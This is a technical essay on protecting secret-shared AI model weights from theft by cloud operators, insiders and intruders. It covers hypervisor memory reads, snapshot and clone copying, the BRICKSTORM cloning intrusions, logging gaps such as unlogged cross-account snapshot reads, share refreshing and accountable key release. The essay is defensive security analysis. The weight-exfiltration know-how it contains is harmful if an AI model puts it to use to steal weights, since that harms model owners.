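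Live migration is the other common reason to copy a guest's memory. It lets a provider repair a physical machine without shutting down the virtual machines on it. The hypervisor copies a guest's memory to another host while the guest keeps running, recopies whatever changed in the meantime, and briefly pauses the guest to copy the last part. Weights don't change during inference, so one pass captures the whole share. The pauses can be very short. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) cites a system that saved a running machine's changes up to 40 times a second, with interruptions of a few milliseconds. A migration ordered through the management server should leave an event there, but it will not appear in the guest's own log.

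### A share in memory

A's server restarted about once a week in June. After each restart, the share took 13 minutes to load and then stayed in memory until the next one. A log of file reads therefore covers only the load, about 0.13% of the week, and does not record anything that happens to the copy in memory the rest of the time.

The server could unload the share between queries, but it would take another 13 minutes to reload it before answering the next one. The log would also fill up with legitimate loads, making an extra one harder to spot. An owner who has split the weights only for storage doesn't have this problem, because neither server needs to load its share.

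### Forwarding, approval and temporary access

An intruder cannot erase entries that the server has already forwarded to another machine, so the operator should forward the hypervisor's logs as well as the server's. Mandiant notes that vCenter does not by default forward records of refused network connections or of commands typed on the management server itself, so the operator would have to set this up. Forwarding doesn't help when a read creates no log entry.

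Two-person approval requires a second administrator to agree before the first can do anything sensitive. Suppose A has 20 administrators, and each has a 1% chance of being willing to steal a share in a given year. The chance that at least one is willing is 18%, but the chance that at least two are is only 1.7%, and those two still have to find each other. These figures assume that the administrators decide independently, which they don't if their manager tells them to steal a share.

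Approval also depends on knowing who is asking. Mandiant's article describes a criminal group that phoned companies' help desks, posed as employees and had passwords reset, first for an ordinary account and then for an administrator's. A thief who can do this once can try it again with the second approver. Mandiant recommends that companies never reset an administrator's password over the phone.

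A can also remove standing access, so that administrators have no permissions until they request them for a particular task. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of a review by the security consultancy NCC Group, describes how AWS does this for its own staff. An administrator receives a token that covers only certain systems and soon expires. Quotas limit how many systems each administrator can affect, and colleagues must review any change to the rules for who gets a token.

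Recording requests for hypervisor access may be the most useful of the three measures against a rogue administrator, because it creates an entry before a read that might not leave one. For example, the access log may not show that he copied the server's memory at 03:40, but the permission system will show that he requested access to the hypervisor at 03:30, when no maintenance was due. The request doesn't show what he did with the access, so the owner would have to ask him.

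Emergency accounts weaken the measure. Mandiant advises companies to reserve the full administrator role for "break glass" accounts, which staff use only when normal access fails. Someone using such an account can still read the share without leaving a log entry, so any login with it should alert the owner at once. According to Redford and Kuan, AWS's design has no emergency procedure for bypassing its controls.

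### Designs that exclude the provider's staff

Redford and Kuan reviewed the AWS Nitro System, which runs the virtual machines that AWS rents out through EC2 and is unrelated to the Nitro logger. Liguori writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that typical commercial hypervisors give administrators full access to the system, whereas the Nitro System has no equivalent of root. Separate hardware cards handle storage and networking, and the hypervisor is small and has no login.

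AWS claims that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host or read a customer's memory. Its staff do maintenance through a fixed set of commands, none of which returns customer data. As a result, AWS engineers can't debug a faulty production machine in place and sometimes have to reproduce the problem on separate equipment. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS extends the claim to its machines with GPUs, the processors that run most AI models, and names model weights among the data the provider must not be able to reach.

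Redford and Kuan checked seven claims and concluded that the design fully supports all of them. AWS commissioned the review, which took place in early 2023. The reviewers interviewed AWS engineers and read internal design documents, but did no practical testing. They left out the hypervisor, the firmware, the hardware cards and physical security, and they do not guarantee that the system AWS built matches the design. The review is good evidence that AWS did not plan a way for its staff to get access, but much weaker evidence that no way exists.

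The claim about stored data covers only encrypted disks, and customers can choose unencrypted ones, so the owner of a share should require encryption in the contract. AWS records every administrative command, including refused ones, but the Nitro development team created and manages that log. A customer therefore relies on AWS's word and a reviewer's reading of the design for assurance that the log contains nothing alarming.

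AWS has since replaced part of that trust with a mathematical proof. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) announced a small program that sits beneath the hypervisor and controls the tables that map each guest's memory to the real machine. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through this program, so it can no longer fetch page 912 on its own. AWS's researchers proved that guests' private data stays hidden from the hypervisor and from other guests, apart from what the design deliberately releases. The computer-checked proofs and models took about 260,000 lines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) gives the figure as 330,000.

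Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* explains that the proof covers only the commands that start, run and shut down a virtual machine, and assumes that the hardware and compiler work correctly. Becker, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, discuss extending the work to the management of attached devices, which would matter for a server that computes on GPUs. The program runs only on machines with AWS's Graviton5 processor, which the GPU machines that AWS named in 2024 do not use. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and proofs, but they would still need to confirm that AWS runs the code they inspected, because AWS builds, signs and installs it.

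None of this protects the share from operator A, whose administrators have root on the virtual machine it rents from AWS. To protect data from a customer's own administrators, AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated compartments that share no memory or processor cores with the rest of the customer's machine. An enclave has no permanent storage and no login, and Wilson lists multi-party computation among its uses. If the inference service runs in an enclave, A's administrators cannot read the share from its memory unless the software A installed there is designed to let them. The owner would have to inspect that software and check that the enclave is running it.

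### Encrypted memory

Confidential virtual machines rely on the processor, rather than the provider's design, to keep guest memory private. The processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never receives, so the hypervisor gets only ciphertext when it reads a page or copies one during live migration.

This protection depends on how well the chip maker designed it. *Security Analysis of Encrypted Virtual Machines* (2016) found that a hostile hypervisor could still reach guest memory under AMD's first design. AMD and Intel have since strengthened their designs. In 2025, academic researchers broke the memory encryption of current Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap devices to the connection between processor and memory, an attack that requires physical access to the server.

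Encrypted memory therefore protects well against a virtualisation administrator working remotely, but less well against someone in the data centre. It does not protect against the root user inside the guest, who sees the memory decrypted. To prevent this, the owner and A would have to agree on a server version with no administrator login, and the owner would have to verify that A is running it. The owner can do so using an attestation, a signed statement from a processor with this feature of which software it started.

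Encrypting a guest's memory also prevents the hypervisor from inspecting it for intruders. The hypervisor can still record requests to the virtual disk, so the owner can encrypt the memory and have the hypervisor log when the server loads its share.

### Accountable virtual machines

The hypervisor, which can read without leaving a log entry, could itself keep the log. Haeberlen and colleagues designed a system that works this way and does not require the customer to trust the hypervisor.

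1. The owner and A agree on the exact contents of A's server, and the owner keeps a copy.
2. A's hypervisor runs the server. It logs every message in and out, along with every event that a rerun could not predict, such as the precise moment of a timer signal.
3. Each outgoing message carries a signed hash of the log up to that point. B and the clients keep these hashes and pass them to the owner.
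4. The owner fetches the log, compares it with the hashes and reruns the server from its own copy with the logged inputs. If the rerun sends a different message from the one in the log, A's server was not running the agreed software.

The server's operator cannot escape detection by altering its hypervisor. If it falsifies the log, the log won't match the signed hashes, and if it accurately logs incorrect behaviour, the rerun fails. The owner can then show the log and the signed hashes to a third party, who can repeat the check without trusting either side.

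The log leaves out what the server reads from its disk, because the rerun reads the same data again. The owner would therefore see every read of the share that the server's own software made, even if A's kernel log had lost the entry. The thief with the stolen backup password sent his login and copy command over the network, so the rerun would repeat both. The audit would still pass, because Haeberlen and colleagues count anything the agreed software does in response to its inputs as correct. The owner would have to look through the rerun for suspicious reads.

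The researchers tested the idea on cheating in Counterstrike, an online shooting game. They examined 26 cheats from discussion forums, found that their system would catch all of them, and confirmed this by running four. But only four of the 26 were detectable however the cheater built them, such as one that gives unlimited ammunition and so produces impossible messages. The other 22 were detectable because the player had to install them inside the virtual machine. A wallhack, which lets a player see through walls, could go undetected if it ran outside the virtual machine, because it only reveals information and does not change what the game sends.

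The rerun also misses a share copied from the hypervisor, because A's server sends B and the clients the same messages whether or not someone is reading its memory. Haeberlen and colleagues promise "completeness", meaning that a full audit finds every fault, but they define a fault as network output that the agreed software could not have produced, so a silent read doesn't count. They suggest that a hypervisor the customer can trust, on hardware that encrypts memory, could prevent some leaks, but this would bring back the trusted components that the design was meant to avoid.

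The overhead would also be high for a share server. The game lost only 13% of its frame rate, and its log grew by 148 megabytes an hour after compression. But the round trip between two machines rose from 0.2 milliseconds on bare hardware to more than 2 with virtualisation and logging, and to about 5 once the system also signed every message. If the two operators' servers need 1,000 exchanges to answer a query, the extra delay would total almost five seconds, although faster signatures would reduce it. Rerunning a 37-minute log took 33 minutes, and the prototype supported only one processor core. An owner with enough hardware to rerun A's server could run that server itself, and would then no longer depend on A to keep the shares apart.

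### The operator as an institution

Each of these measures uses one person or layer to limit another. Approval requires a colleague's consent before an administrator gets access, and encrypted memory uses the processor to limit what the hypervisor can read. If A owns its building, machines and hypervisors, all five roles in the table belong to people who work for A. Its managers can have one employee request access and another approve it, choose which reads the capture points cover, and let a technician open the server. In that case, no log A writes can show the owner that nobody read the share, however well A seals the log and however many witnesses cosign it.

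Haeberlen (2009) writes in *A Case for the Accountable Cloud* that customers' data sits on machines they cannot control, and that without solid evidence neither side can hold the other responsible when something goes wrong. His examples include a data leak to a competitor that the customer learns about, but if operators pool the shares of a model's weights, the owner may never find out.

The owner can refuse to let one organisation hold every role. A could rent its servers from a provider that keeps its own staff out of them, and run its share in an enclave or a confidential virtual machine that A's administrators can't enter. A then couldn't read the share from memory on its own. The provider would still control the hardware, and with an enclave also the hypervisor, so it would replace A as the party most able to read the share without leaving a log entry. The owner gains if the provider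 has less reason than A to want the weights, and if B's share is with a different provider.

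## Snapshots, clones and backups of a share

Even if operator A keeps its administrators out of the share server's memory, it may leave copies of the share elsewhere. If the server is a virtual machine, a storage system keeps its disk as one large file or a series of numbered blocks. Anyone who administers the storage or the hypervisor can copy that disk without logging in to the server.

### Copying a disk from outside the server

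A snapshot preserves the contents of a disk at one moment. When an administrator orders one, the storage system typically freezes the disk's current blocks and writes later changes elsewhere, so the server keeps running. The administrator can then copy the frozen blocks at any later time. A clone is a second virtual machine built from such a copy. Hypervisors can also include the server's memory in a snapshot, and the snapshot then contains the share in decrypted form.

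None of this requires a system call on A's server, so the kernel there records nothing. To read the share, the thief attaches the copy to his own machine and opens the file. That machine's kernel may log the read, but the thief controls that log. Only making the copy is likely to leave A a log entry, either on the hypervisor's management server or in the cloud account.

In the June example, the kernel logged the account "backup" opening the share because the backup program ran inside the server. Many backup products instead copy whole disks through the hypervisor. If A switched to one of them, the share server's log would no longer show these reads, even though a program still copied the share every night.

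### Copies that operators make routinely

A thief may not need to make a copy, because an ordinary operator already has several.

| Copy | Why it exists | Who can read it without touching A's server |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Lets staff undo a failed software update | Virtualisation or cloud administrators |
| Clone | Gives staff a realistic test machine | Anyone with rights on the test system |
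| Replica | Takes over if a disk or storage unit fails | Storage administrators |
| Backup | Protects against deletion and ransomware | Backup administrators, and sometimes a contractor |
| Disaster-recovery site | Takes over if a building is lost | Staff at the other site |
| Retired disk | Left over after a repair or upgrade | Technicians and recycling firms |

With a replica, a nightly backup and a recovery site, A has four full copies of the share, and the kernel's log covers reads of only one.

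Snapshots of a share are also cheap to keep. According to AWS's *How Amazon EBS snapshots work*, the first snapshot of a disk contains all its data, and each later one adds only the blocks that have changed. A share doesn't change between re-splits, so a year of daily snapshots takes about 8 terabytes, the same as one snapshot. A therefore has little financial reason to delete old ones, and anyone who can open one gets a complete copy of the share.

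### The BRICKSTORM intrusions

Intruders have stolen secrets from cloned machines. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder return to a system unnoticed. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, mostly at law firms, software providers, outsourcing companies and technology firms, and attributes them to groups with suspected links to China. In *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security blame Chinese state-sponsored actors and warn that they can steal cloned snapshots of virtual machines and extract login credentials from them.

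None of these reports mentions model weights. But the cloned machines included password vaults, and a thief needs to read a share only once, as with a password.

In at least two of Mandiant's cases, the intruders used VMware's vCenter to clone machines that held an organisation's credentials. The originals probably had security software installed, but the intruders never switched the clones on, so the software never ran on them. vCenter logged the cloning, and Yoder and colleagues reproduce the entries for one clone, made on 1 April 2025.

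| Time | What vCenter recorded |
|---|---|
| 03:37:40 | The built-in administrator account ordered a clone |
| 03:37:49 | Cloning began, from one host to another |
| 03:42:07 | The clone was complete |
| 04:05:40 | The same account ordered the clone's deletion |
| 04:05:47 | The clone was gone |

The whole operation took 28 minutes. The entries give the machine, the hosts, the times and the account, but the account is built in, so its name does not identify a person. They also do not show what happened in the 23 minutes between the clone's completion and the order to delete it, such as which files the intruders opened or where they sent them.

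A clone of a share server would probably be easier to notice, because copying 8 terabytes takes 13 minutes at 10 gigabytes per second, or more than two hours at 1 gigabyte per second, and requires that much free space. Some storage systems avoid both the delay and the extra space by letting the clone refer to the original's blocks, so A should not rely on the size of the share to reveal a clone.

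Yoder and colleagues advise searching for clones that the built-in account made and soon deleted, especially any made between 01:00 and 10:00 UTC, which is evening and night in the United States. A can use a simpler rule because it has little reason to clone a share server. Every clone or snapshot of one should alert both A and the owner.

The rule fails if the management server has no record of the machine. CISA reports that the intruders could also create hidden virtual machines, and recommends a tool that searches for machines missing from VMware's list.

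At one organisation that CISA investigated, the intruders reached vCenter with the credentials of a managed service provider, an outside firm that runs systems for its customers. If A and B hire the same firm to manage their hypervisors or backups, one stolen account could give access to both shares. The owner should ask about these contractors as well as cloud providers.

Intruders have also taken over the products that make the copies. Ukhanov, Sislo and colleagues (2026), in *From BRICKSTORM to GRIMBOLT*, report that a related group had exploited Dell's RecoverPoint for Virtual Machines since at least mid-2024. ThaiCERT's *APT Group Exploits Dell Zero-Day Vulnerability to Breach VMware Systems Since Mid-2024* (2026) describes the product as a backup and disaster-recovery system. The product came with a built-in password that gave an attacker full control. Mandiant told The Hacker News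 (2026) that it knew of fewer than a dozen affected organisations but did not know the full scale of the campaign.

Ukhanov and colleagues describe how the intruders used the Dell systems to stay in the network and reach other machines, but do not mention any theft of disk copies from those systems. However, a recovery system handles copies of other machines' disks, so an intruder who controls the system might obtain the share without ordering a clone.

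### How long the evidence lasted

The BRICKSTORM intruders went undetected for 393 days on average. In many of the cases Yoder and colleagues studied, the intrusion had lasted longer than the victim kept its logs, so the investigators could not find out how the intruders first got in. At the organisation CISA investigated, the intruders had access from at least April 2024 to 3 September 2025, almost 17 months.

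CloudTrail's free 90-day history covers less than a quarter of the 393-day average. Keeping logs for 393 days would not be enough either, since some intrusions last longer. The count of "at least two" cloning cases may also be too low, because entries for older clones could have expired before anyone looked.

Records of snapshots and clones take up almost no space. If A makes 100 copies a day across all its systems, and each produces a kilobyte of entries, the log grows by about 37 megabytes a year, so A can keep it for as long as the model is worth stealing. The owner needs the old entries even after re-splitting the weights, because an owner who learns in 2027 of a break-in during 2025 will want to know whether anyone copied both shares that year.

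Some evidence survived the long delay. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM from a system, and investigators found it only in old backup images. Yoder and colleagues also recommend using a Windows record of connections to each server, because it often goes back much further than ordinary event logs.

Old backups are therefore useful evidence, but they are dangerous if they contain the share. A can avoid this conflict by putting the share on a separate disk, which it never backs up, and keeping backups of the system disk for years.

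### Snapshots on AWS

Elastic Block Store (EBS) is AWS's virtual disk service. Until July 2021, customers could not log direct reads of an EBS snapshot's contents. AWS (2021) then let them log these reads as CloudTrail data events and promoted the option as a way to detect unauthorised access.

A snapshot's owner can also let another AWS account use it. AWS calls this sharing the snapshot, which is unrelated to secret sharing. Suppose a thief has stolen the password of A's cloud administrator and has his own AWS account. The table shows what A's CloudTrail records would contain.

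| Action | Entry in A's records |
|---|---|
| Someone creates a snapshot of the share's disk | Yes, by default |
| Someone gives another account access to it | Yes, by default |
| The other account copies the snapshot | Yes, as `SharedSnapshotCopyInitiated` |
| The other account makes a disk from it | Yes, as `SharedSnapshotVolumeCreated` |
| Someone in A's account reads its blocks directly | Only if A has turned on data events |
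| The other account reads its blocks directly | No |

The last row is the most serious gap, because A cannot close it by changing its logging. AWS does not send data events to the snapshot's owner when another account reads the blocks. The remaining evidence is the permission change that gave the other account access. If A already had a backup snapshot of the share, that change may be the only trace of the theft in A's records. It should trigger an alert at once, because the thief may have copied the share even if the permission is withdrawn an hour later.

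Logging direct reads within A's own account is still worthwhile. At the 512-kibibyte block size in AWS's examples, reading 8 terabytes takes about 15 million requests. Recording them all would cost about $15 at the price AWS lists for S3 data events. If A's backup software doesn't use direct reads, there should normally be none, so a single request is enough reason to investigate.

### Encrypting, deleting and counting copies

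Encryption limits who can use a copy. AWS lets customers make a snapshot public only if it is unencrypted. To share a snapshot encrypted with a key that it manages, A has to give the other account access to both the snapshot and the key. A cannot share a snapshot encrypted with AWS's default key. A thief with enough rights in A's account could get around this by copying the snapshot under a different key, but the copying would create a management event.

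The protection ends once a thief has made a readable copy. AWS's *Use Amazon EBS snapshots that are shared with you* tells recipients of an encrypted snapshot to copy it into their own account and encrypt the copy with their own key. If a thief does this, withdrawing A's key does not affect the thief's copy.

When the storage system encrypts the disk, it decrypts the data for anyone who has the right permissions, including a thief with an administrator's password. A can instead encrypt the share on its own server before writing it to disk, so that every snapshot and backup contains only ciphertext. But if A stores the key on the same disk, a clone of that disk contains the key too. Yoder and colleagues recommend that password vaults keep their keys in a server's TPM chip. Alternatively, a separate service could hold the key and release it only after logging the request.

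A snapshot that includes memory defeats all of these, because the server's memory contains the decrypted share. Only encrypted memory protects against that.

AWS's *Amazon EBS snapshots* explains that deleting a snapshot removes only the data that no other snapshot refers to. If A took a snapshot every night in June and deletes the one from 1 June, the share's blocks remain, because the snapshot from 2 June refers to them. A has to delete all thirty to remove the blocks. Some operators lock their backups against deletion for a fixed period to protect them from ransomware, so A may be unable to erase a share when the owner asks. If A encrypted the share before it reached any backup, A can instead destroy the key, which makes every copy unreadable, including those on tapes and retired disks.

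The simplest solution is never to back up the share. Most organisations have to back up their important data, but an owner who keeps the original weights can split them again if A loses its share. An owner without a copy could use a two-of-three scheme instead of backups.

A needs an inventory of the copies that do exist. *View EBS snapshot details for your AWS account or organization* (Chandapillai and Nagwekar) describes how to list all the EBS snapshots in an account or a group of accounts. Such a list helps to find forgotten snapshots, but it does not include tapes, old disks, or snapshots that a thief has copied to his own account.

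An inventory can also miss copies that exist only briefly. A clone that lasts 28 minutes has about a 2% chance of existing when a daily inventory runs. A should therefore compare the inventory with the log. Every entry that records a new copy should match either an item in the inventory or a later entry that records that copy's deletion. The owner still has to trust A to list everything.

### Refreshing the shares

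An owner who cannot be sure that A has erased every copy can make the old copies useless by replacing the shares, which cryptographers call proactive secret sharing. The owner could split the weight 37 again, into 15 and 22 instead of 81 and 56, as before, but the operators can also replace the shares themselves without anyone seeing the weight.

1. A and B agree on a random number from 0 to 99, say 34.
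2. A adds it to its share: 81 + 34 = 115, which is 15 modulo 100.
3. B subtracts it from its share: 56 − 34 = 22.
4. Both erase their old shares and the number 34.

The new shares still add up to 37, but an old one and a new one do not.

| | B's old share, 56 | B's new share, 22 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's old share, 81** | 37 | 3 |
| **A's new share, 15** | 71 | 37 |

A thief who has 81 from an old backup at A and 22 from B's server has learned nothing about the weight. The two shares sum to 3, which differs from the weight by the random number. He doesn't know that number, so every weight is still equally likely.

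The random number therefore needs as much protection as a share. A thief who has 81, 22 and 34 can add them to get 137, which is 37. An intruder still on A's server during the refresh can read the 34, or take A's new share afterwards. The BRICKSTORM intruders stayed for more than a year on average, so monthly refreshes would not have removed them. Refreshing protects against a thief who copied a disk and left, or who found an old tape, unless he also has the other share from the same month.

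Suppose a thief copies each of two shares once, on unrelated days in the same year. If no old copies are kept, the chance that both stolen copies come from the same refresh period is about 1 in 12 with monthly refreshes and about 1 in 52 with weekly refreshes.

Backups give a thief more time to collect matching shares. If he copies B's share on 20 June and A keeps backups for a year, he has until the following June, rather than the end of the month, to get A's matching share. B's backups likewise give more time to a thief who has stolen A's share. Neither operator can prove to the owner that it has erased its old shares.

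### The cost for terabyte shares

Every weight needs its own random number. If the operators used the same number for every weight, a thief with mismatched shares who guessed one weight correctly could work out the rest. For a trillion weights, the random numbers take up 8 terabytes, as much as a share.

A could generate the 8 terabytes of random numbers and send them to B, which would take nearly two hours over a link of 10 gigabits per second. Alternatively, the operators could agree on a 32-byte seed and each expand it into 8 terabytes of numbers. This requires almost no communication, but the guarantee then depends on the thief's limited computing power, and he could convert an old share into a new one by stealing only the seed. The seed seems the better choice if the operators create it in memory and erase it immediately after use.

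At 10 gigabytes per second, each server needs about 27 minutes to read its old share and write the new one. Each also needs 8 terabytes of spare disk space, because it should keep its old share until a test query shows that the new shares work together. If A switched to 15 while B was still using 56, the model would compute with the weight 71. A three-server system in the style of *PUMA* stores 16 terabytes per server, so the time and the spare disk space both double.

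Monthly refreshes would therefore each take a server less than half an hour of disk work and write 96 terabytes a year. This is little extra work for a server that already loads its share once a week. Each refresh also adds a legitimate full read to each log, which an auditor can recognise because both operators' logs should show one at about the same time.

The larger cost falls on an operator that keeps its old copies. A refresh changes every block, so the next snapshot of the share's disk takes up a full 8 terabytes again. If A kept a year of monthly snapshots, it would store 96 terabytes instead of 8, and at 5 cents per gigabyte per month its bill would rise from $400 a month to $4,800. The owner could ask to see the bill, because snapshot storage that grows by 8 terabytes after each refresh is a sign that A has not erased the old shares.

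### Unextractable Protocol Models

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that makes pieces of a model expire without secret sharing. Many strangers train and run the model together over the internet, each holding a few of its layers. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until he had collected every layer.

Their defence periodically changes neighbouring layers in ways that cancel out. Suppose one layer multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 5, for a total of 30. The holders agree on the number 2, then multiply the first layer by 2 and divide the second by 2. The layers become 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later they do the same with 5, and the layers become 60 and 0.5. An attacker who combines the older 12 with the newer 0.5 gets 6 instead of 30. In a real model the layers are large matrices,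 and the holders use a random invertible matrix and its inverse instead of single numbers.

The researchers tested the method on two small language models, the larger of which has about a billion parameters. Changing the layers every 30 seconds added 3% to the time the larger model takes to answer, 0.1% to its network traffic and 10% to its GPU memory use. After 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days at that rate, the models' outputs were almost the same as before. Rounding errors build up with each change and eventually ruin a model stored at low precision, so the researchers keep a high-precision copy on disk and apply the changes to that. This copy could also end up in a backup. Refreshing secret shares doesn't cause rounding errors, because modular arithmetic is exact.

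The main difference is that a thief who combines old and new secret shares learns nothing about the weights, while one who combines mismatched layers can train them until they fit. The mismatched layers behave almost like an untrained model at first, and Long and colleagues found that training them to fit took at least 60% of the computation needed to reach the same quality from scratch. An attacker could save up to 40% of that computation, which would be worth a large sum for a frontier model, although nobody has measured the saving at that scale.

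The holders of neighbouring layers also know the random matrix they have just used, just as A and B know the 34, so the researchers make anyone who leaves wait two changes before rejoining. They assume that most participants are honest, and they tested everything on a single machine.

With only two operators, an honest majority means that both are honest. Each would hold about half of the model's real layers, in altered form, and could try to train the missing half. Combining their current halves would immediately give them a working model, as combining two current shares would. An owner who needs to serve a model quickly might prefer this method to MPC, which is far slower. But the owner would need the same records of who copied each operator's disk, and a leaked half would be more serious than a leaked share.

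## Releasing the decryption key only after a log entry exists

Logging reads requires a capture point for every copy of the share, and operator A may have four full copies, not counting any that a thief makes. The owner can instead encrypt the share and log each release of the decryption key, so that one capture point, where the key is released, covers every copy. A stolen backup tape or cloned disk then contains 8 terabytes of ciphertext, and whoever has it must request the key before reading it.

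Backups also stop producing alarming log entries, because the "backup" account can copy the encrypted file every night without the key. A key request from that account is therefore a clear sign of trouble.

The owner should encrypt the share before sending it to A, so that the operator has to make a logged request for the decryption key before it can read the share even once. If the share arrived unencrypted, the operator could copy it before the log of reads began.

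### Why the operator cannot hold the key

*Making Decryption Accountable* (Ryan, 2017) describes a compromise Ryan made with his parents as a teenager. When he went out, he left a sealed envelope with a note of where he was. His parents could open it if he did not come home, and if he came home on time, he could see that they had not opened it.

An encrypted file doesn't show whether someone has read it, because anyone with both the ciphertext and the key can decrypt a copy on any computer without changing the original. If A held the key to its own share, it could decrypt a backup on a laptop and leave no evidence for the owner to find.

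Ryan concludes that a hardware device has to hold the key and control its use. This device, the guard, stores only the decryption key, a signing key, and the top hash of the latest log version it has seen. Ryan does not settle who should make it, but suggests a group of companies with reputations to protect, drawn from several countries. Everything that follows assumes that nobody can extract the guard's keys.

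In Ryan's design, the guard itself decrypts the data. Passing 8 terabytes through a small device at each restart would be slow, so a system for shares would probably use a common shortcut, in which the owner encrypts the share with a random 32-byte data key and then encrypts that key with the guard's public key. At a restart, the guard decrypts the data key and gives it to A's server, which decrypts the share. The guard's private key never leaves the device, but the data key does, so an operator could keep a copy.

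### One release, step by step

Suppose A's log of key releases has six entries on 29 June. In the two-digit hashes of the earlier June log, entries 1 to 4 combine to 64, entries 5 and 6 combine to 19, and the top hash is 25. A's server restarts on 30 June and needs the data key.

1. The server asks the guard for the last top hash it saw. The guard answers 25.
2. The server submits a signed request to the log, naming the account, the share and the reason. The request becomes entry 7, with the hash 45.
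3. The log server returns the new top hash, 96, with an inclusion proof (19 and 64) and a consistency proof (19, 45 and 64).
4. A's server sends the guard the request, the new top hash and both proofs.
5. The guard hashes the request and gets 45. It combines 19 with 45 to get 72, and 64 with 72 to get 96, so the request is in the log. It combines 64 with 19 to get 25, the hash it had stored, so the new log only adds to the old one.
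6. The guard decrypts the data key, returns it to A's server and replaces 25 with 96 in its memory.

If A skips the second step, it has no inclusion proof and gets no key. If A deletes an old entry, the consistency proof fails. A can therefore run the log server itself, because the guard accepts nothing from A without proof.

The main advantage over a kernel log is that the entry exists before the guard releases the key. A kernel log leaves a gap between a read and its entry that an intruder can exploit. While the guard works, the log can't undercount key releases, but it can overcount them if the power fails after the entry is written and before the key is released.

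### Checking that the guard and the owner see the same log

Ryan points out that the protocol described so far is insecure, because A could show the guard and the owner different versions of the log. The guard cannot reliably exchange checkpoints with other readers to catch this.

The guard also has a second service. The owner sends it a number that nobody could have predicted, say 58213, and the guard signs that number together with its stored top hash. If the guard signs 58213 with 96, and the owner's copy of the log also has the top hash 96, the guard and the owner have the same log. The fresh number stops A from replaying an old signature. The number could instead be the date joined to that day's closing value of a stock exchange, which anyone can check later.

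The owner should repeat the challenge often, because a signature from 10 June proves nothing about a release on 11 June. If A blocks the challenge or withholds the log, Ryan advises assuming that the agreement has broken down. The owner should then treat A's share as stolen.

Ryan describes two kinds of log entry. An entry can contain a hash of the ciphertext, which shows the owner which data the guard decrypted, or a value that nobody can link to a particular ciphertext, which shows only how many decryptions took place. The owner of a share should choose the hash, because after a refresh, a request for last month's share is suspicious even during a scheduled restart, and a count alone would not reveal it.

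*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), a formal analysis of certificate logs, finds that the data a protocol makes public determines which parties can be held accountable. For example, an auditor needs the fields that a certificate authority signed in order to blame that authority. Similarly, each key request should carry A's signature, and preferably also the signature of the administrator who made the request. Otherwise A could claim that the log server invented the entry.

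### Splitting the key among trustees

If a single guard holds the decryption key, someone who breaks into it can decrypt any stolen copy of A's share without creating a log entry, and A's server cannot load the share if the guard fails.

*Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (Cheval, Moreira and Ryan, 2023) describes a version in which several trustees each hold a piece of the decryption key, and a set number of them can decrypt together. Each trustee is an automatic process that makes the same checks as the guard and answers the same challenges. The paper suggests that charities and foundations could run the trustees as cloud software, or that each trustee could be a dedicated chip.

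If the owner requires three of five trustees, two can be offline without delaying a restart, and two dishonest ones cannot decrypt anything. The owner should challenge all five, because A could show different logs to different trustees. Every release involves at least three trustees, so if no more than two are dishonest, at least one honest trustee has the request in its log and will sign a top hash that includes it.

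Cheval and colleagues checked the protocol with ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and can prove that none exists. In its model, the attacker controls every public message but cannot break the cryptography. The researchers proved that if someone encrypts a secret and another party later learns it, the log contains the decryption request, as long as the person who encrypted the secret can then read the log and the log's proofs are correct.

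Earlier verifications had simplified the log to a plain list or a trusted database. Cheval and colleagues wanted to include the Merkle tree, but ProVerif often failed to finish when they gave it the tree and the protocol together. They instead listed seven properties that the protocol needs from a log, including that an entry stays in the log when others are added and that two logs with the same top hash have the same entries. They proved that Merkle trees have these properties, then proved the protocol secure for any log that has them. They had to extend ProVerif to do this, but each proof then took less than two seconds.

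The machine-checked proof covers only the single-guard protocol. It assumes that trustees follow their rules, and it leaves out threshold decryption, so each trustee in the model holds a complete key. The claim about three trustees out of five therefore depends on the counting argument above.

### What accountable decryption can promise

*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal more exactly. Its system has an encryptor, who sets a policy for when decryption is allowed; a decryptor; and a judge, who examines the evidence. In the example, these are the owner, operator A, and whoever settles disputes between them. Ideal accountable decryption has two properties.

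- **Non-repudiation.** A decryptor who breaks the policy cannot escape punishment.
- **Non-frameability.** Nobody can get a decryptor punished for following the policy.

Li and colleagues explain why this ideal fails in practice. The decryptor decrypts on his own machine, so he can withhold the evidence or supply false evidence, and the judge never learns of the violation. Their argument is essentially Ryan's and is not a formal impossibility proof. Their remedy is also a trustee that holds the key.

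They define two practical versions. If the owner trusts the trustee, the trustee must also supply genuine keys and evidence. If the owner doesn't trust the trustee, a compromised trustee must be unable to read the data, and someone must have some chance of noticing the compromise.

The Portex system gives each ciphertext a random serial number, so each one needs its own key, which must be requested separately. The trustee runs on protected hardware, and inspectors also test its honesty by posing as ordinary users, requesting keys and checking that the matching log entries appear. This should catch a trustee that cheats routinely, but it would probably miss one that made a single secret key for a thief.

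For that case, Li and colleagues rely on someone finding a second key. The decryptor uses a secret random number to help create each key, so a working key made without that number must come from the trustee. As with leaked shares, this method won't catch a thief who never shows anyone the key.

This test also undermines their claim that a compromised trustee cannot read the data because it holds only part of each key. A trustee that can make a working key of its own can use it to decrypt. An owner who worries about the guard could encrypt the data key twice, once for the guard and once for a key that only A's server holds, so that neither could open a stolen backup alone.

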